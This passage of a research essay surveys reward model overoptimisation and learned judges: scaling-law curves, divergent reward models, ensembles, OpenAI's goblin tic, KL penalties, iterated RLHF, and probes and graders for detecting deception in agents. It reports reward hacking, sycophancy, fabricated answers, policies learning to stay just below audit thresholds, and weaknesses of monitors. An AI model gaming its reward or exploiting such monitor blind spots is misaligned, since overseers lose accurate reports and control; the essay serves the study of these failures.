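Those figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models, because responses grew so long that 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. As β varied, the change in the policy levelled off at about half of what 1/β implies. A real run with the penalty set for t = 10 might therefore end up nearer t = 5, but this one set-up is not enough evidence to rely on that factor elsewhere.

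### The curves of 2022 and later measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

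The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The number a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly the damage builds up. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). In the toy model the KL divergence is t², so d equals t, and the gain over the starting value is d(1 − 0.1d), which is the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1. However, the toy model describes reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues found the logarithmic form for reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty.

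"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held. Even sampling at that scale moves the policy relatively little, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 here. The toy model peaks at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, since each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

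Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy of six billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. This counts against the worry that stronger policies always find more errors. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

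They attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on outputs unlike their training data. In their example, a reward model that has only seen cases where longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In image classification, this would be called a shortcut under distribution shift. The experiment cannot show what label bias would add, because its labels were constructed to agree with the gold score.

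The same pattern has appeared in methods like direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods and reports that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they can start to over-optimise before finishing one pass through the data.

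In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written lists of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% at the end. The medical decline is small, but the 360 steps after the peak raised only the proxy score.

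More data of the same kind raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. The reason is that optimisation amounts to picking the best of many random draws, and the largest of M draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log M. A developer who lets K grow faster than log M risks over-optimising.

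In their experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled them. That 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log M fitted practically as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact form is uncertain, but under both forms each doubling of the data adds little to the peak score. The researchers selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

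### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

The sixth prediction was that reward models with the same held-out accuracy would diverge on shifted data. Training a policy causes such a shift, and Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* how much the results can differ. They built one reward model on a small Qwen model and another on a small Llama model, using preference pairs from the same pool, and matched the two reward models' accuracy so that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against each reward model for 600 steps.

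To see what the policies had learned, they asked about 300 studies, laws, novels, towns and other things that do not exist, and also put ordinary factual questions to them:

| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
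| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model's scoring included a fact check. The Qwen reward model scored confident, specific answers above honest admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained against it invented almost everything. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and its policies learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. Comparing the two reward models by accuracy would not have warned a developer of either behaviour.

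Agreement with users' wrong suggestions did not increase in any of these runs. Both reward models scored agreeing answers about the same as other answers, although the gold reward was much lower for agreeing answers. As the covariance rule implies, training spread an error that the score rewarded but did not change the frequency of this one, which the score did not penalize.

This strongly supports the idea behind the sixth prediction, but the two reward models differed in pretraining and in how much preference data they needed to reach the same accuracy. Testing the strict form of the prediction requires varying only the random seed.

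### Ensembles and the errors they share

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models provide that test, because models of the same size differ only in their seeds. While a policy was being trained on summaries, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the models had different pretraining seeds. This matches the prediction, but some of the drop in agreement may have occurred only because a trained policy's summaries are more alike and so harder to rank consistently.

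If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models into ensembles of five. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score declined during training most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of different pretraining seeds.

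Several bad habits persisted whichever ensemble the policy was trained against. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After training, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members alone. Summaries and the longest passages copied from the source both doubled in length, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

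Averaging reward models cannot remove a habit that all of them score highly. Changing the random seed affects only what the training data leave undetermined, so a cue that predicts the labels in those data, like the doctors' ink on skin lesions, misleads every model. The sixth prediction is therefore right about only part of the error. The models share the rest, so comparing them will not reveal it.

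Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in a formula. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ. Their average is then as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with independent errors. In a test with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or 1.8.

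The shared part of the error can't be measured from the judges' scores alone either. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Measuring the shared error requires an outside check, such as a verified answer. Afrin and Shihab's estimate of 1.5 used another learned judge as the standard, and noise in that judge can't be distinguished from an error that the others share, so the real figure may be higher.

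Ensembles do help within these limits. On school mathematics problems, choosing answers by the average score of five judges instead of one judge's score raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, for a model that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. But longer training can erase the benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a panel of evaluators first improved at mathematics and then got worse while the panel's reward kept rising. The policy had learned templates of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

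### The goblins in ChatGPT

These experiments used small models and simulated raters. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case in a widely used product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

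GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared nearly 80 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

The instructions explain some of that, since they ask for playful language. To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs with the creature words higher than those without.

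Comparing outputs for the same task is a sound method because the task's difficulty affects both sides equally, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness should then score it higher. Adding and removing the creature in otherwise identical answers would show whether the word itself raises the score, but OpenAI reports no such test and does not say how much higher the answers with creatures scored.

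OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from one setting to the other, and describes a loop that could have strengthened it. Some of the model's outputs were used as examples in later supervised training, so a word that the reward had made common in one round was already common at the start of the next. A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

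OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the wording. OpenAI does not report whether another tic replaced the goblins, which would be a case of bias substitution.

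OpenAI's account also does not establish that the reward came from a learned model. OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", whereas in the GPT-4o case it named users' ratings as the source. In separate research, it has used both a reward model trained as a classifier and a fixed reasoning model that judges by a written rubric. Either could have produced the Nerdy score. A trained reward model might have learned the association from its preference data, or a fixed judge might have interpreted "playful" in a way nobody intended, without any preference training.

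The case is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts in reward models, but good evidence about what happens once a policy is trained against the score. An unnoticed bias in the score became a visible habit of the model. The habit spread to responses that had never earned the reward, and it continued after the feature that caused it was gone.

### How far penalties and fresh labels limit the damage

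Developers reply that training can stop before the true reward collapses. They say the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, and new labels can correct the reward model as the policy changes. Both claims have some experimental support.

In the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. With the penalty well below its usual strength, the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger settings. Each setting was run only once, and even the larger drop is small. On this evidence, much of the proxy gain under an ordinary penalty comes from exploiting the reward model's errors, but the answers don't get much worse overall. However,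 when asked about things that do not exist, some of these same policies invented details in nearly every answer, a serious fault that an average reward can hide.

It is less clear how the penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so a strong penalty gave no better result than a short run. They warn that this may depend on the settings they used. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in this kind of training, but writes that a higher penalty reduces it at a given distance, though reaching that distance takes more training steps. The choice of reference model also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference model during training gave better results than weakening the penalty,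 whether from the start or in stages.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large reward errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty can make the policy as good as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are less rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but that is reassuring only where the error has no direct link to quality. The toy model has no heavy tails, yet its true reward falls without limit because the length that raises the score also drives readers away.

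Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on the same problem. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's human preference data, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how often the policy gave in when a user disputed a correct answer:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
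| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| With a reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 |

The KL penalty undid about 40% of the increase in sycophancy, the ensemble about half, and retraining almost three quarters. All three reduced the gain in helpfulness. Retraining had an advantage because the reward model learned from exploits found in a deliberate search by another model. Sycophancy doubled in this experiment but did not grow in the one with the Qwen and Llama reward models, where agreement earned no extra score. The human preference data used to train this reward model favour agreement, which probably explains the difference.

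Fresh labels address the problem most directly because they cover the responses the policy writes now, as Gwern's argument about self-limiting errors requires. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. By that estimate, going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

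*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. The improvement shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method tested.

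The starting point of each round mattered as much as the labels. The most reliable procedure was to retrain the original policy each round with the better reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even though the new reward model no longer rewarded the bad behaviour they had learned, because their outputs had become too uniform for training to find anything better. Restarting discards any useful progress from the last round, so developers who keep building on one model may not want to do it.

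Checks during training are an alternative to retraining. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random fraction of responses and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had overrated the response by too much. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about four points, while rare checks with large penalties were barely better than none. Random checks worked as well as the same number of targeted checks, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check.

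In both studies, the new judgements came from the same source that defined the truth. People who like long or agreeable answers would favour them in every new round, and the reward model would learn that preference again each time.

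## Learned judges of agents: graders, monitors and probes

Language models now also work as agents on long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. A judge of an agent must read a record of many actions and decide whether the agent followed its instructions and reported its work honestly. The six predictions should apply to these judges too, but there is less evidence, because few experiments use long records and researchers lack a large collection of real examples of misconduct.

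### What could play the part of the background

The scenario in which an agent acts is the closest counterpart to the grass behind a cow. If every training example of misconduct takes place in an invented company where a manager threatens the agent, while the examples of good conduct come from ordinary work, a judge can get every label right by recognising the threat. A grader could also rely on the agent's closing summary without checking its actions, since good work usually ends in a clear summary. If one language model wrote all the examples of misconduct, its phrasing could also reveal the label.

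The length of the record can matter even if it doesn't predict the label. Many judges score each step and then combine the scores. If the judge adds them up, the score of a record with T steps is

r(record) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step T)

If a judge sums step scores, adding a constant c to every step's score changes the gap between records A and B by c(T_A − T_B), where T_A and T_B are their numbers of steps. A judge that sums mostly positive scores therefore favours long records. A judge that takes the lowest step score favours short ones, because each extra step is another chance of an undeserved low score. The same choice between summing and taking the minimum arises for process reward models, which score each step of a written solution.

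### Why the training examples are artificial

Lies are hard to label because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to test a detector.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) show how much work it takes to label a model's answer as a lie. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5, given full information about the correct answers, then reviewed these candidates. The review changed about 25% of the labels, but the researchers still found the labels hard to trust. Some models had probably changed their answers at random, and others may have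 adopted different beliefs while playing a role.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions by Claude and other AI systems. Real incidents like these are too few and too varied to supply the thousands of examples that Hopkins and colleagues used to train each detector, so researchers deliberately get models to misbehave. The tests in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) include models told to convince a user that they are human, and models fine-tuned to know a user's gender but keep it secret.

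Each of these methods can leave a cue, such as an instruction to deceive. The statements they produce may also not be real lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that many earlier models that researchers had trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, which makes both good and bad detector results on them hard to interpret.

### Rewards learned from robot behaviour

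Simulated robots avoid the labelling problem, because the researcher writes the true reward and can compute it for any behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They recorded runs of varying quality, labelled the better run in each pair by the true reward, and trained a small neural network on 52,326 such preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

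| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward does not depend on joint speed, but speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in those runs, so even a small weight produced a large score.

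The error in the feeding task came from a relevant feature, the spoon's distance d in front of the mouth. Almost all recorded runs approached from the front, where d is positive, so the scores −d and −|d| rank them identically. Behind the mouth, d is negative, and −d keeps rising while −|d| falls. The network had learned something close to −d, so the robot pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

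The scratching task fits the second prediction, that learners neglect a reliable cue when it is hard to extract. Whether a scratch counts depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact. The network received all this information but did not learn to combine it, even when it was larger or trained on more data. Success rose sharply when the researchers supplied a ready-made signal for "scratched".

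A learned judge can also fail because it can't observe something the task depends on. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A grader that reads an agent's summary but not its actions has a similar limitation, though none of these experiments tested one.

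Training on noisy preferences, drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, led to far worse policies than training on perfect preferences, even though held-out accuracy was at least as high. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

These results strongly support the first prediction for small networks trained from scratch. They are weaker evidence about judges built on language models, which have already learned much about the world. The data may also have been less varied than the number of preferences suggests, since 324 runs can form 52,326 pairs. The fifth prediction did not hold in the reaching task, where performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant features.

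### Shortcuts in the policy

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its judge is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end.

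The reward was correct, but running to the end and fetching the coin had always earned the same amount in training, so nothing favoured one goal over the other. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for the corresponding failure in a judge, where the learned reward itself depends on a spurious correlation.

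A capable agent can do the wrong thing because its policy is at fault or because the judge is, and scoring the bad behaviour with the judge shows which. In CoinRun, a run that misses the coin earns 0, so the fault is in the policy. The judge is at fault in the reaching task, where the learned reward gave an average of 45.0 to the spinning robot and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

More varied levels helped in CoinRun, where a better judge would not have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This is more encouraging than the Waterbirds results, where a network could memorise the exceptions. Levels that vary continuously probably make memorising harder.

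### Direct translators and human simulators

In CoinRun, anyone can see where the coin is, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which the people who supply the labels can't see what matters. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

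A predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture must in some sense have computed that somebody would tamper with the camera. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple situations, where people can be confident of the answers, and hope that its answers will also be truthful in complicated ones.

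Two rules would fit those answers:

- The direct translator finds the fact in the predictor's internal activity and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator both output "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when a thief visibly carries it off. If the diamond is gone but the camera has been made to show it still in place, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes".

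This is a shortcut problem in which the core feature is the state of the vault and the spurious feature is what a person would believe about it. Situations that fool people would correspond to the waterbirds on land, and people would label them wrongly. If labellers err in 1% of the training examples, a perfect translator disagrees with 1% of the labels and a perfect simulator with none, so training would favour the simulator. Developers could stage a theft themselves and record the truth, but a rule that simulates a better-informed person would fit those labels too.

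With error-free labels, the two rules have equal loss, so which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. Training could instead produce a rule that imitates a person if the predictor's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them takes more computation than the imitation does.

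The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers such a case. One proposed solution was to reward answers that are hard to predict from the video alone, since a translator's answers depend on facts the video doesn't show. But a reporter could treat the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers, use them to pick a story consistent with the video, and answer from that story.

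These arguments are about the worst case. Like Yudkowsky's count of possible rules for smiles, they do not show how often training would produce an unintended rule, though experiments on language models give some idea.

### Probes for truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tries to avoid human labels altogether. Its method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's internal activity on each. A probe turns the two recordings into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statement is true. Training minimises

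[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

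They then tested which property the probes found in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to 50%. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. With contrast-consistent search, a substantial number of the 50 probes identified the word perfectly and others did not, although they differed only in their random starting values. This fits the sixth prediction.

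Real prompts don't end with "Banana", so a second experiment used a more natural cue. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict regardless of the review. That looks like a small version of the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word for Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt.

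Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model's activity contained the information even when the other probes missed it. This matches the fourth prediction.

Labels do not solve the problem completely. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search and a method that uses labels, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), the probes were trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and failed on statements containing "not". It attributes the failure to language models separating true from false statements along two dimensions of their internal activity rather than one. Training on affirmative statements alone doesn't determine which direction in that plane also works for negated ones.

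### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception, not just false statements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces one of their results on role-playing scenarios. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963, meaning it scored a random deceptive response above a random honest one 96.3% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest responses, it caught 86.7% of deceptive ones.

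von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, subjected such probes to conflict tests. They had three language models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it, so those instructions alone revealed whether it was true. In the second, the researchers pasted both answers after the character's instructions, much as the makers of Waterbirds pasted different birds onto one kind of background.

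A third test set truth against obedience. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is guessing and lower values mean that the probe tends to rank false answers as the more truthful ones:

| What the probe learned from | Instructions differ | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
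|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

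The results support the first prediction. Most of the earlier probes did well when the instructions revealed the answer, and several fell below chance when they didn't. The probe in the fourth row was trained on pairs with identical prompts, so it could not use the instructions as a cue, and its result barely changed in the second test. But it almost always scored a wrong answer that followed the instructions higher than a right answer that disobeyed them. In its training data, the honest reply repeated information from the prompt and the dishonest one contradicted it, so honesty and obedience probably went together.

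The new probe's perfect score on the third test was expected, because its training data had separated truth from obedience. Its result on the second test is better evidence that the earlier probes had relied on such cues, but other cues remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

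These figures also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is playing a character. If answers given in character didn't count as lies, some of the probes' "errors" would be correct. Conversely, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models reliably deceive with statements that are true but misleading, so even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception.

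Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, give a reason to expect probes to disagree on new data. They repeatedly found a direction in a model's activations that distinguished deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and searched again. They found 20 directions in a model with three billion parameters and almost 100 in some larger models. Many different probes can therefore fit the same examples, and some of the directions may track features that accompany deception rather than deception itself.

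### Fine-tuned detectors and model graders

A grader can read the whole record and reason about it, which might make it less dependent on surface cues than a linear probe. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to answer whether the assistant in a record had lied. Their examples were lies the models had produced themselves, so the style of artificially written text could not explain a failure. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking a model without the fine-tuning.

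Surface similarity between lies predicted whether a detector trained on one kind would catch another. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in role-play. Training on several kinds of lie did not help with new kinds, whereas in CoinRun modest variety in coin position was enough. This may be because coin positions vary along one line, while kinds of lie have no such simple order.

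Shortcuts are only one possible explanation. The detector had to report whether it had lied, and a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In the prompting tests, models did better when asked about another AI system's conduct than when asked about their own. The detector could also have learned from noisy labels to recognise patterns, such as agreement with a user, that were wrongly labelled as lies.

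The graders that supply such labels make errors too. Hopkins and colleagues compared five models with a human annotator on seven categories of example. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 100% of the sycophancy examples, 70% of the misleading explanations (those that hid the real reason for an answer), and 60% of the game examples. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on every example of deliberate underperformance but only 30% of the misleading explanations. A majority vote of all five models did no better than GPT-5 alone in any category, as one would expect if the graders share some errors. Each category had at most ten examples, judged by one person, so the exact percentages mean little.

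Larger models are better graders, consistent with the third prediction. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the same study, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. *Did you lie?* covers a wider range of sizes, with 31 models from two billion to a trillion parameters. When the researchers prompted these models to lie, all four of the paper's detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

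The improvement did not carry over to 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities got much worse. A grader that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Part of that advantage comes from the test itself, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to check what the models believed.

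### Long records and false alarms

Most of these experiments use a single question and answer. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes carried over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Length may have acted like the background in an image, although longer conversations also differ in other ways.

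*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to the practical task, with records of agents that use tools under pressure. It replayed records from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's internal activity. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many cases at the thresholds a monitor would need.

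A long record makes the false alarms worse. If each neutral turn has an independent 2% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a blameless record of n turns is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a monitor flags any record with one suspicious turn, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns independently, it will flag 18% of harmless ten-turn records and 64% of harmless 50-turn records. False alarms in real records are probably not independent, but the monitor will still flag long records more often than short ones, whatever the agent did. Its error rate therefore has to be measured on whole records of realistic length.

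The probe in *AgentDecept* read a second model's reaction to the record, so it could use only what the text revealed. Monitors that read the agent's own internal activity could in principle detect more, and Lindsey argues that they are increasingly needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a grader of written reasoning to examine. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

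## Which remedies carry over from images

Researchers have tried four main remedies for image classifiers that rely on backgrounds: giving some training examples more weight, changing the pictures, retraining only the last layer, and penalising dependence on the spurious feature. Each has a counterpart for reward models, but the image versions usually depend on knowing which examples break the correlation, and preference data seldom include that information.

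### Giving some examples more weight

Standard training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for little in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

J(θ) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(x, y; θ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Better results on landbirds in forests cannot lower this quantity while the model still fails on waterbirds in forests. The method needs a group label for every training example.

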